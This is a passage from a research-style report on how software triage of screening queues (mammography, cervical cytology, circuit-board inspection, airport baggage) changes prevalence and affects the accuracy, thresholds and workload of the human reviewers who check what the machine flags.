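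Evans and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

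The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight, so all 15 had visible signs.

The table compares these results with those of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, whose 758 mammograms were discussed earlier. Those researchers also had their radiologists reread the list with AI marks after a six-week break. The values of d′ and c are again calculated as if each group of readers were a single person.

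| Readings | Share with cancer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | About 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | Ordinary screening level | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, study without AI | 50% | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
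| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, study with AI | 50% | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

In both studies, readers without AI marks used a more liberal criterion when half the women had cancer. But d′ also changed, rising by about 0.4 in one study and falling by about 1.1 in the other, so a shift in criterion can't fully explain either result. If higher prevalence made readers search more thoroughly, d′ should have risen in both.

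Differences between the settings, including the lack of earlier images in the Stockholm study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, probably explain some of this. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers took an extra look at 1,345 mammograms flagged by software. They dismissed more than half after reviewing earlier images, and recalled only 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Readers given a list selected by software therefore don't necessarily recall women freely, at least when they have the usual information.

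The consequences of a false alarm also differed between the clinic and the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain their result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. That is a good argument about effort, but a false alarm in the laboratory doesn't lead to a biopsy. If readers therefore treated false alarms as less serious, their criterion for calling a scan abnormal would fall even without a change in prevalence.

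It is even uncertain whether readers perform better or worse in a laboratory. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, along with some they had not. The radiologists performed better on average in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Evans and colleagues found the opposite difference in d′.

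A cleaner experiment would be hard to run. Evans and colleagues explain that radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of the women in a screening clinic had cancer. In a laboratory with realistic prevalence, they would have to read thousands of normal mammograms to see a useful number of cancers.

### Expectations and reading time

Researchers can change what radiologists expect without changing the images. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists. The radiologists read sets of 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, after being told that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal. They spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22.

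The extra time may not have improved accuracy. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that, in earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays, readers looked longer when they expected higher prevalence, but their accuracy did not differ. Announced prevalence had much the same effect on the novices in the baggage search by Ishibashi and colleagues.

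If the same holds for screening, knowing that software has removed the normal scans may slow radiologists down, even on images no harder than before. That would further reduce the hours saved. However, the stated prevalence in these studies ranged from 30% to 73%, and a change from 0.6% to 2% might have little effect.

Radiologists may also respond differently when one type of lesion is rare than when disease in general is rare. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had radiologists and novices search medical images for three kinds of lesion whose prevalence ranged from 2% to 40%. The radiologists missed the most common kind more often than the rarer ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, while the novices missed all three about equally often. Radiologists' knowledge of the lesions may have mattered more than how often each one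 appeared.

### The Córdoba trial

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a trial in Córdoba, Spain, of 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Esperanza Elías-Cabot's team applied two strategies in parallel. In ordinary double reading, two radiologists read each examination independently. In the other strategy, software cleared the low-risk examinations without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

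The reading workload was 63.6% lower with the software. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Dividing the numbers of detected cancers and recalls by the number of examinations that radiologists read shows roughly how common each was in the filtered queue.

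| Per 1,000 women screened | Ordinary double reading | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read | 1,000 | 364 |
| Cancers found | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 48 | 55 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations read | 6.3 | 20 |
| Share of examinations read that led to recall | 4.8% | 15% |

A radiologist reading the filtered queue would have seen a detectable cancer about once in every 50 examinations, instead of once in about 140 to 160. The radiologists reading this queue recalled about one woman in seven.

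The rise from 4.8% to 15% mostly reflects which examinations the software removed. Comparing both strategies on the same 364 examinations better measures how the readers' decisions changed. The published totals don't allow an exact comparison, but they do show the smallest possible increase. Even if all 48 women recalled by ordinary double reading were among those 364, the recall rate for these examinations would have been 13.2%. With the software it was 15.1%, so the rate for the same images rose by at least about two percentage points. The increase was larger if ordinary readers had also recalled women whom the software cleared, which is likely.

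Sources conflict on whether this increase was acceptable under the trial's own rules. A noninferiority test checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. Allegretto writes that the recall rate achieved noninferiority, but according to the trial's abstract it was "not noninferior" and 14.8% higher. The abstract is more authoritative because it is the researchers' own summary. The abstract's 95% confidence interval for the increase is 9.0% to 20.6%, so recall clearly rose, whatever the margin was.

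### Was the higher recall rate due to prevalence?

Higher prevalence could plausibly have caused an increase of this size. The filter multiplied the odds of cancer in the queue by up to about 2.8, which on a logarithmic scale is only about a fifth of the way from ordinary screening to a list in which half the women have cancer. If radiologists respond to the logarithm of the odds, the criterion shifts in the two enriched studies imply a shift of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in Córdoba.

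The smallest change consistent with the trial's totals is a rise in the false-alarm rate from about 11.7% to 13.4% of the healthy women whose examinations stayed in the queue. In the equal-width model used earlier, lowering the threshold by only about 0.08 would produce this rise. A filter can therefore noticeably increase recalls even if its effect on radiologists is much weaker than in the enriched studies. The estimate has all the same problems as those studies, so it shows only that prevalence is a possible cause.

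The results for different types of imaging suggest that prevalence was not the whole explanation. Some women had ordinary digital mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers. The filter reduced the workload by 62.1% for mammograms and 65.5% for tomosynthesis, so it must have raised prevalence by similar factors. But detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points with mammograms, while both stayed stable with tomosynthesis.

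If prevalence alone had shifted the threshold, recall should have risen for both types of imaging. But the layered images of tomosynthesis may leave fewer ambiguous cases, and the best threshold depends less on prevalence when readers can distinguish normal from abnormal scans well. The software may also have been less helpful on tomosynthesis.

A bigger problem is that the radiologists using the filter also had AI support when they read the remaining examinations. A mark on the image can draw attention to a cancer the reader would have missed, and it can make a harmless spot look suspicious. Both effects resemble those of higher prevalence, since readers find more cancers and recall more healthy women.

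The same hospital had earlier introduced AI support without a filter. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared women screened before and after the change. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000 and recall from 5.4% to 6.1%, a relative increase of 13%. That increase in recall is almost the same as the 14.8% in the later trial, even though radiologists still read every examination and the software had not changed the mix of cases.

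The earlier comparison was not randomised, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. In an American before-and-after study in the same review, recall barely changed when AI marks were added to tomosynthesis images (11.8% before, 11.7% after). So marks don't always raise recall, but the marks alone could have produced the Córdoba results.

Marks can also make radiologists more conservative. In the Stockholm study, they lowered the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and c rose by about 0.4. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set the software's threshold to match the false-alarm rate of radiologists in ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer women than the study's readers did. The readers seem to have moved towards the software's standard. With the marks, they found 16 previously missed cancers but missed 39 they had found before.

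In most of the changes, readers withdrew a suspicion of cancer. After seeing the software's output, one reader changed 102 assessments from positive to negative and four from negative to positive. About 30% of the withdrawals concerned women who had cancer. Readers withdrew suspicion more often when they had rated the finding only mildly suspicious, and less often when they had noted several signs of cancer. The software's output may therefore affect decisions more when more of the scans in a filtered queue are ambiguous.

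The Córdoba trial compared only a full list without marks and a filtered list with them, so it cannot separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the marks. To do that, researchers would need to compare full and filtered lists both with and without marks, and give readers the same access to earlier images each time.

### Simulated and real recall rates

Sossavi and colleagues pooled five triage studies and found that detection stayed about the same, with a ratio of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), while recall fell by 11% (4% to 18%). Four of the five studies were simulations based on old decisions. In a simulation that only clears examinations, neither recall nor detection can rise, because clearing an examination can remove a recall or a detection but cannot add one. This may explain why the pooled results seem to conflict with the Córdoba result.

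The table shows three of the simulations and two trials. The pooled estimate includes MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, as its fifth study, but not Córdoba.

| Programme | Method | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with triage | Recall, without and with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, tomosynthesis | Simulation | 8.6, 8.2 | 3.6%, 2.8% |
| United States | Simulation | 6.5, 6.5 | 7.1%, 6.4% |
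| Denmark | Simulation | 6.9, 6.8 | 2.5%, 2.1% |
| Sweden, MASAI | Trial | 5.1, 6.1 | 2.0%, 2.2% |
| Spain, Córdoba | Trial | 6.3, 7.3 | 4.8%, 5.5% |

In the Danish simulation, the software could also recall women itself, so the totals could have risen. In the other two simulations, the lower recall rates followed from the method, so they are not evidence about how radiologists behave.

The two trials had the opposite result, but both combined triage with AI support. In MASAI, radiologists still read every examination, and the software decided only whether one or two of them would read it. It showed marks only on examinations with the three highest scores. According to Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. That instruction could raise recall even if readers' own thresholds stayed the same.

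MASAI also tracked interval cancers, which appear after a negative screen and are needed to estimate how many cancers readers missed. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The arrangement as a whole did not lead to more missed cancers, whatever effect the altered lists had on readers' thresholds.

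Recall does not always rise in practice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recall fell by 20% in the Danish screening programme and stayed about the same in the German one. The review attributes the differences to where programmes set the software's threshold and how they settle disagreements between readers and software.

Disagreements between the software and human readers create another queue of selected cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes 22 readers in Britain who judged 8,732 examinations that needed a further opinion. They correctly overruled many of the software's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were later found to have cancer. Readers' scepticism towards the software may therefore partly offset any tendency to recall more women when many cases in the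 queue look suspicious.

### Reading the scans that software calls normal

The German study by Eisemann and colleagues included the opposite kind of queue, one with almost no cancer. The software offered radiologists a separate list of only the examinations it had tagged as normal, so that they could read them quickly one after another. Some radiologists worked through that list and then switched to another program for everything else.

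The researchers had not anticipated this habit. It moved women with suspicious images into the comparison group, where radiologists read without AI, so they had to change their analysis to correct for it. The habit was partly practical, because the AI program initially lacked a tool for enlarging all four views together, and colleagues could not easily share annotations between programs.

Readers found 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged examinations, or about one in 5,800. A radiologist who read only tagged examinations could go for months without finding one. If rarity makes readers conservative, those who saw the tag should have recalled fewer women and missed more cancers.

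The published counts support only half of this prediction. When at least one radiologist had used the AI program, readers found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. When neither had used it, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. But recall was slightly higher with the program, at 12.3 per 1,000 compared with 10.8 without it.

With so few cancers, the difference in detection could be due to chance. The raw counts don't correct for differences between clinics or radiologists, and they leave out cancers that everyone missed. Often only one of the two readers had seen the tag. The counts give no clear sign that a list of almost entirely normal scans made radiologists more conservative.

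The mix of cases probably contributed little to the overall increase in detection in the German study. After adjustment, radiologists using the program found about one more cancer per 1,000 women. The program also had an alarm that prompted radiologists to reconsider when they passed as normal an examination the software had rated highly suspicious. They found 204 cancers after accepting these alarms, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women, which could account for most of the gain.

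Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal, recall would be 15% lower and detection 17% higher than without AI. These figures assume that radiologists would make the same decisions about the remaining examinations. Recall rose in Córdoba, where radiologists did stop reading the low-risk examinations.

### Cervical samples after HPV testing

In cervical screening, a laboratory test can act as the filter. Cytologists, who look for abnormal cells under a microscope, used to examine every woman's sample. Many programmes now test first for HPV (human papillomavirus), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and send them mainly the samples that test positive. If one sample in ten were positive and these included nearly all the abnormal ones, the prevalence of abnormal samples in the cytologists' queue would rise almost tenfold.

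Cytologists probably have a better reason than radiologists to adjust their threshold. Mammography software uses the same images as the radiologist, whereas an HPV test detects viral genetic material, which a cytologist can't see directly.

An HPV infection can cause mild cell changes that disappear without treatment, so filtering by HPV test raises the share of healthy samples that look slightly abnormal, as well as the share from women with disease. A cytologist who knows that every sample is HPV-positive may give too much weight to these mild changes, especially if she rarely sees an ordinary sample for comparison.

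Evans and colleagues cite evidence that prevalence affects experts' performance in cervical screening, so the switch to HPV testing could well change how cytologists read. Comparing cytologists' error rates before and after the switch would not show how much of a change was due to prevalence, because cytologists in the new system also know each woman's HPV result. That knowledge could make them more willing to report an abnormality even if the mix of samples stayed the same.

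## Machine-then-human inspection in factories and airports

Electronics factories and airport baggage halls have combined automatic and human inspection for decades. A machine inspects every item and passes most of them, and a person confirms or overrules its decision to flag the rest. These workers deal with production targets, customers and colleagues, which laboratory experiments leave out. However, the companies and governments that run these systems publish few figures about them.

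### A circuit-board line

*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes how circuit boards are usually inspected. After soldering, an automated optical inspection machine photographs each board and takes measurements, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated. A test engineer decides in advance what to measure and which values are acceptable. Boards that pass every check move on to the next production step. The rest go to a manual station, where an operator looks at the flagged spots and decides whether each defect is real. If it isn't, the alarm counts as a false call.

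Most alarms are false calls. Siemens' *When automated processes actually slow down production* puts the share at up to 95%, though it gives no data and promotes AI as the solution. In the factory data that Pfab and Rothering used, false calls outnumbered real defects by about 99 to 1. Engineers set the machines cautiously because a defective board that continues down the line costs far more than an unnecessary check. The machines' simple rules also contribute. Griffanti (2026), a master's thesis on circuit board inspection, reports that machines with rigid rules are the industry standard and often have high false-positive rates.

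Several research groups have therefore tried adding a second filter, a machine-learning model that removes some of the false calls before the operator sees them. Based on what factories realistically need, Pfab and Rothering set a target that such a model should remove at least 40% of the false calls and wrongly dismiss at most 1% of the real defects. If 1,000 flagged items include 10 defects, a model that just met this target would leave 594 false calls and about 10 defects. The operator would have about 40% fewer items to check, but more than 98% of the remaining alarms would still be false.

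The mix of flagged items also changes over time. Pfab and Rothering plotted their data and found clusters of similar items that appeared only during certain periods. An operator may get used to one kind of false call and then face another, even if nobody has changed the machine's settings. Most laboratory experiments use the same kinds of items throughout.

### The hit rate of the whole line

The line rejects a board only if both the machine and the operator flag it, so:

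line's hit rate = machine's hit rate × operator's hit rate on the defects that the machine flags

line's false-alarm rate = machine's false-alarm rate × operator's false-alarm rate on the good boards that the machine flags

If the machine and the operator make errors independently, the operator does equally well on flagged and unflagged boards. A factory can then measure each separately and multiply the results.

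Suppose 10,000 boards arrive and 100 are defective. The machine flags 90% of the defective boards and 10% of the good ones. The operator recognises 80% of the flagged boards that are defective and confirms 5% of the false calls as defects.

| | Defective boards caught | Good boards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Machine, then operator | 72 of 100 | about 50 of 9,900 |

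The operator saves about 940 good boards but lets through 18 defective ones that the machine had flagged. She can't raise the line's hit rate above the machine's, because she never sees the boards that the machine passed.

Now suppose the machine and the operator tend to miss the same defects. The operator would still recognise 80 of the 100 defects if she saw every board, but the 20 she would miss include all 10 that the machine misses. She therefore misses only 10 of the 90 that reach her, and the line's hit rate rises from 72% to 80%. The other 10 she would have missed don't lower the hit rate further, because the machine has already missed them.

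Misses shared by the machine and the operator are harmful if the operator checks every board and the factory rejects any board that either one flags. The table shows the line's hit rate under both rules.

| Rule for rejecting a board | Independent errors | Operator also misses all the machine's misses | They never miss the same defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag it | 72% | 80% | 70% |
| One flag is enough | 98% | 90% | 100% |

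In the middle column, 10 defects escape under either rule. A factory that wants to catch them needs a different kind of test.

Repeated inspection in factories usually finds fewer defects than it would if the inspections' errors were independent. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, cites a 1957 report on ball bearings in which a first inspection found 63% of the defects and a second found a further 16%. The second inspection caught only about 43% of the remaining defects. If it had been as effective as the first, the two together would have found 86% instead of 79%. The remaining defects may have been harder to see, or inspectors may have become less willing to reject bearings once defects were rarer.

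Industrial engineers call the drop in detection at successive inspections the fault rate effect. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), by Colin Drury and colleagues, attributes the limited value of reinspection to this effect. The article models inspectors as conservative signal detectors and compares ways of combining two of them. The choice of method changed the system's performance by only 5% to 10%. The differences in the table above are larger, but the table keeps both thresholds fixed, whereas the model first optimized each inspector's rewards and penalties. If a board needs two flags to be rejected, each inspector should flag it more readily than she would alone. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) applies the same kind of model to a person working with a camera system.

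The formulas don't predict what happens when a factory changes the machine's settings, because the operator's hit rate may also change. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, ran into a similar problem at a Hewlett-Packard plant that put about 50 types of board through a series of electrical tests. The condition of the boards at each test depended on how strict the earlier tests had been, and this relationship could be very complex. To measure it, they would probably have had to run experiments under every possible testing policy.

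Chevalier and Wein instead assumed that only the expected number of remaining defects mattered. Even then, they could not collect all the data they needed, although their simplified policy seemed much better than the plant's old one. The effect on a human operator is probably even harder to predict, since her threshold can change with the mix of boards.

### Defect rates and inspectors' accuracy

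Industrial researchers studied the effect of rare defects decades before psychologists named the low-prevalence effect. In 1968, Harris gave each of four groups of inspectors work with a different defect rate and found that inspectors caught a smaller share of defects when defects were rarer. Baker and Schuck calculated d′ from his data in 1975, found no significant differences between the groups, and said that Harris had been wrong about accuracy. Embrey points out that both results can be right, because the hit rate can fall while d′ stays the same.

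In 1969, Fox and Haslegrave studied how factory inspectors checked screws. When the screws lay still, inspectors' hit rate rose linearly with the share of defective screws. When a conveyor belt moved the screws past at 52 feet (about 16 metres) a minute, the defect rate made no significant difference. Embrey suspects that the belt's speed overwhelmed any effect of the defect rate. If so, a higher defect rate in the queue may not help an operator who has too little time to look.

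The most informative of these studies is Drury and Addison's *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), which covers ten months of normal production at a glassworks. Inspectors examined every item, and special examiners then rechecked samples of the accepted and rejected glass. After twelve weeks, the factory moved the examiners closer to the inspectors, who then got the recheck results much sooner. The percentage of missed faults fell by half, and d′ rose significantly.

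Nobody knew the true condition of every item, so Drury and Addison estimated the inspectors' hit rate from the samples:

hit rate = (1 − x)(1 − a) / [(1 − x)(1 − a) + y × a]

Here a is the share of items that inspectors accepted, x is the share of rejected items that were good, and y is the share of accepted items that were faulty. The numerator is the share of all items that were faulty and rejected, and the denominator is the share of all items that were faulty.

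The inspectors caught a smaller share of faults in weeks when the incoming glass was better, as signal detection theory predicts. According to Embrey, the inspectors' thresholds followed the theoretical line only after the faster feedback began.

Drury and Addison's own analysis suggests another reason. The inspectors seemed to be keeping the share of faulty items in the accepted glass constant, and the company judged them partly on that share. If inspectors aim for 1% faulty items in what they accept, and reject almost no good glass, they must catch 91% of the faults when 10% of the incoming items are faulty. At 5% they need to catch only 81%, and at 2% about half. Meeting the target could therefore make their hit rate fall sharply, even if they could recognise faults as well as ever. Participants in laboratory experiments rarely have such a target, so researchers could easily overlook this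 explanation there.

Embrey cites a 1957 article by McKenzie and Pugh, who found that social pressure from workmates often led inspectors to change their judgements even though quality had not changed.

Embrey notes that Drury and Addison analysed the glassworks inspectors as a group, which could hide a few people with poor skills or unsuitable thresholds. The special examiners probably faced the same changing customer demands as the inspectors, so their judgements were an imperfect standard. The study also had no comparison group that kept the slower feedback, so another change at about the same time may have contributed to the improvement.

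Chi and Drury (1998) had ten people inspect numbers printed on computer-generated chips, under different defect rates and payoffs. The best-fitting model allowed for "sluggish beta", the same shortfall in adjustment as in the experiments described earlier.

In Embrey's own laboratory experiments, people adjusted appropriately to a new defect rate in the next session if they received feedback, and to a change within a session if the researchers had warned them. The result for warnings is more encouraging than those of the baggage-search experiments described earlier, in which announcements about prevalence had little effect on errors. Warning inspectors takes little effort, so a factory that changes its machine's settings could reasonably try it.

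The glassworks inspectors saw every item, so their results show how people respond to the defect rate but not how they cope with a queue of machine-flagged items.

### Dividing the work

The usual argument for machine-then-human inspection is that machines are good at searching and people are good at judging what the machines find. *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (1983), by Drury and Sinclair, supports this. Inspectors and a prototype device each checked the same 162 metal cylinders. The device located most of the faults but was less consistent than the inspectors in deciding which faults were acceptable, and the inspectors did significantly better overall.

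Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani (1998), in *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection*, found that people working with a machine took much less time and made fewer errors than people inspecting parts by hand. But strictly dividing searching from deciding may not be the best way to combine people and machines. Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of best system performance*, compared a person working alone, a computer that searched while a person decided, and a person and computer that shared both tasks. The shared system performed best. One likely reason is that a person who also searches can find defects the computer missed, which a person at the manual station of a circuit-board line cannot do.

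These results come from older technology, and a modern machine may judge faults much better than the 1983 prototype did. The models that remove false calls from circuit-board queues already make some of the operator's judgements, but they do not help her find defects on boards that the inspection machine has passed.

### Wrongly overruling the machine

Factories seldom publish how often operators overrule a correct alarm, and their routine records may not show it. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a production line on which one operator labels each flagged pin good or bad. A second operator then examines the bad ones under a microscope and marks any without a defect as "False Scrap". The factory can therefore count how often the first operator wrongly confirmed an alarm, but the second check doesn't cover the pins the first operator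 cleared. A defective pin among those stays recorded as good unless somebody finds the fault later.

This could also affect a model that learns from the operators' labels. If operators often clear a certain kind of real defect, the model may learn to clear it too, in which case future operators will never see it.

Checking a sample of the cleared boards would help, but the sample has to be large. Suppose an operator clears 95% of flagged boards, and 10% of the boards she rejects are good. By Drury and Addison's formula, her hit rate is about 90% if 0.5% of the cleared boards are defective, and about 83% if 1% are. In a sample of 200 cleared boards, the factory would expect to find one defective board in the first case and two in the second, far too few to tell the cases apart.

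Industry sources suggest that false calls make operators too ready to dismiss alarms. Siemens says alarm fatigue causes operators to miss defects, and *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) says too many false rejects reduce operators' confidence. Neither gives a measured rate. The explanation is plausible because an operator who has dismissed many alarms could easily dismiss the next one out of habit.

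*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes the opposite concern. Software screens images of sensors for a particle detector and selects those for an inspector to check. About 85% of the images need no human inspection. The developers expected that inspectors who saw only selected images would tend to trust the software and confirm every one as abnormal, so they mixed in some normal images. They did not report an experiment comparing inspectors' decisions with and without the added images. Operators' trust may depend on how often the machine is right, in which case a line with 99% false calls and one with mostly genuine alarms would lead to opposite errors.

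Commercial secrecy makes such questions harder to answer. Pfab and Rothering examined four earlier studies of automated quality checks for circuit boards, and none had released its data or code. One of the four reported a decision threshold that let no defects through, but the researchers had apparently chosen the threshold using the same data they tested it on, which a factory can't do for boards it hasn't made yet. Pfab and Rothering used a public dataset and released their own code.

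### Hold luggage and cabin bags

Hold-baggage screening works much like the circuit-board line. A scanner checks every suitcase for material that resembles explosives, and bags that set off no alarm normally continue to the aircraft without anyone looking at the image. If a bag sets off an alarm, an officer examines the image and either clears the bag or sends it for further checks, such as a chemical swab or a hand search. At a traditional cabin checkpoint, an officer checks the image of every bag for guns and knives as well as bombs.

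Even after a scanner filters hold luggage, bombs are too rare for the officer who reviews its alarms to learn from experience. Suppose one suitcase in 100 million contained a bomb, and the scanner raised an alarm for that suitcase and for 10% of the harmless ones. About one in 10 million suitcases in her queue would contain a bomb, ten times the rate in all hold luggage. If she reviewed 100,000 images a year, she would expect to see one bomb in a century. Apart from tests and the fictitious threats that some airports insert into images, practically every alarm in her career would be false.

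The bags in the hold-luggage officer's queue are also harder to judge than ordinary luggage because they contain things that the scanner could not distinguish from explosives. Dense foods such as chocolate and cheese can trigger an alarm. An officer screening cabin bags sees these difficult bags among many easy ones, and she can raise the hit rate above the machine's own by noticing a weapon it has not marked. The hold-luggage officer can only lower the hit rate, by clearing a real threat, because she sees only the bags that the machine has flagged.

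In a study published in 2013, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether newly trained checkpoint officers are subject to the low-prevalence effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes the design. Officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers were better at finding threats in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

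This is evidence that professional training doesn't remove the effect. But the set with many threats always came fourth, so practice may explain part of the improvement in the last two sets. The officers were also newly trained, so the study can't show how officers perform after years at a checkpoint where almost no bags contain threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier laboratory experiment with a similar design, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms.

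Figures from real airports are scarce and easy to misread. The same article cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, taken from press coverage of covert tests at American airports. Undercover agents in those tests also tried to carry forbidden items on their bodies, so the figure reflects failures of the whole checkpoint, including body searches, rather than how often officers miss a weapon in an X-ray image.

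Governments keep many details secret, including the standards that scanners must meet and the full results of covert tests, because an attacker could use them. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the hit rate for hold luggage, which depends only on the scanner's hit rate and the share of its correct alarms that officers uphold.

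## Time pressure and fatigue when every case is difficult

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds for an easy case and 70 for a hard one. If 80% of her cases are easy, she averages 30 seconds per case and can review 120 an hour. If only 20% are easy, she averages 60 seconds, so a quota of 120 an hour gives her half the time she needs.

To change the first mix into the second, software has to settle 75 of every 80 easy cases, leaving 5 easy and 20 hard ones out of every 100 incoming cases. The number of cases falls by 75%, but the work only halves, from 50 minutes to 25. If a manager cuts staff hours by 75% to match the number of cases, reviewers have 12.5 minutes for that work. If they still spend 20 seconds on each easy case, they have less than 33 seconds for each hard one.

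The German reading times given earlier suggest a smaller gap in breast screening. If the 57% of examinations that the software tagged as normal take 16 seconds each and the rest take 30, removing the tagged ones saves about 41% of the reading time. These times are medians, so the estimate is rough.

### Speed and accuracy

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with a diffusion model. In this model, a reviewer collects small, noisy pieces of evidence for "target" or "not a target" and keeps a running total. She answers when the total reaches a threshold on either side. Let v be the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, and a the distance from the starting point to each threshold. If the noise adds a variance of 1 per second, then:

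accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × v))

average time = (a / v) × tanh(a × v)

Evidence builds up quickly in easy cases and slowly in hard ones. If the rate v is 0.45 for easy cases and 0.077 for hard ones, a threshold of 9 gives the example's times of 20 and 70 seconds. To average 30 seconds on the new mix of cases, the reviewer has to lower her threshold to about 6.

| Threshold | Easy case | Hard case |
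|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 seconds, over 99.9% correct | 70 seconds, 80% correct |
| 6 | 13 seconds, 99.5% correct | 34 seconds, 72% correct |

Hurrying adds almost no errors on easy cases, but it raises errors on the 20 hard cases from 4 to nearly 6. A quota that did little harm with the old mix of cases can therefore do much more harm with the new, harder mix.

The model also shows why reviewers should be free to divide their time between cases. If a system cuts the reviewer off after exactly 70 seconds on every hard case and she gives the likelier answer, she is right 74% of the time. If she instead stops when she has enough evidence, taking 70 seconds on average, she is right 80% of the time. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026), a work of economic theory, gives an example in which this freedom changes which source of information is better. A decision maker who buys exactly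 twenty labels makes fewer errors with crowd labels, but one who can stop early or continue, and buys twenty on average, makes fewer errors with expert labels.

A reviewer who expects few targets starts closer to the "not a target" threshold. Lowering both thresholds increases the effect of this starting point, so time pressure could make a mistaken belief about prevalence more harmful. However, psychologists developed the model for decisions that take a second or two, and reading an X-ray involves searching as well as judging. Some hard cases also contain so little evidence that extra time hardly helps.

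### Vigilance, mental load and decision fatigue

A reviewer whose work gets worse during a shift may be bored, worn out or increasingly inclined to give the default answer. Removing easy cases could affect each of these problems differently.

Boredom is the usual explanation for the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection during long, monotonous watching. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth then asked air force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Such findings led to rules requiring baggage screeners to take a break every 20 to 30 minutes. If monotony is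 the cause, a filter that removes the easy cases should reduce the decline.

Fatigue from mental load builds up when work demands sustained effort. Here a filter could do harm, because easy cases give reviewers short rests.

Decision fatigue is the claim that making many choices pushes people towards the default or the safest option. A moderator might start leaving every doubtful post up, or passing every one to a supervisor. A queue with fewer but harder cases should reduce this effect if the number of decisions causes it, but could make it worse if the cause is the effort behind each decision.

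### Reading mammograms in reverse

The largest test of vigilance in working reviewers comes from England, where two people read every screening mammogram. Both usually read a batch in the same order, so if attention fades, they are least attentive to the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether readers would find more cancers if one of them read the batch in reverse order. Their trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres, and a computer randomly chose the reading order for each batch.

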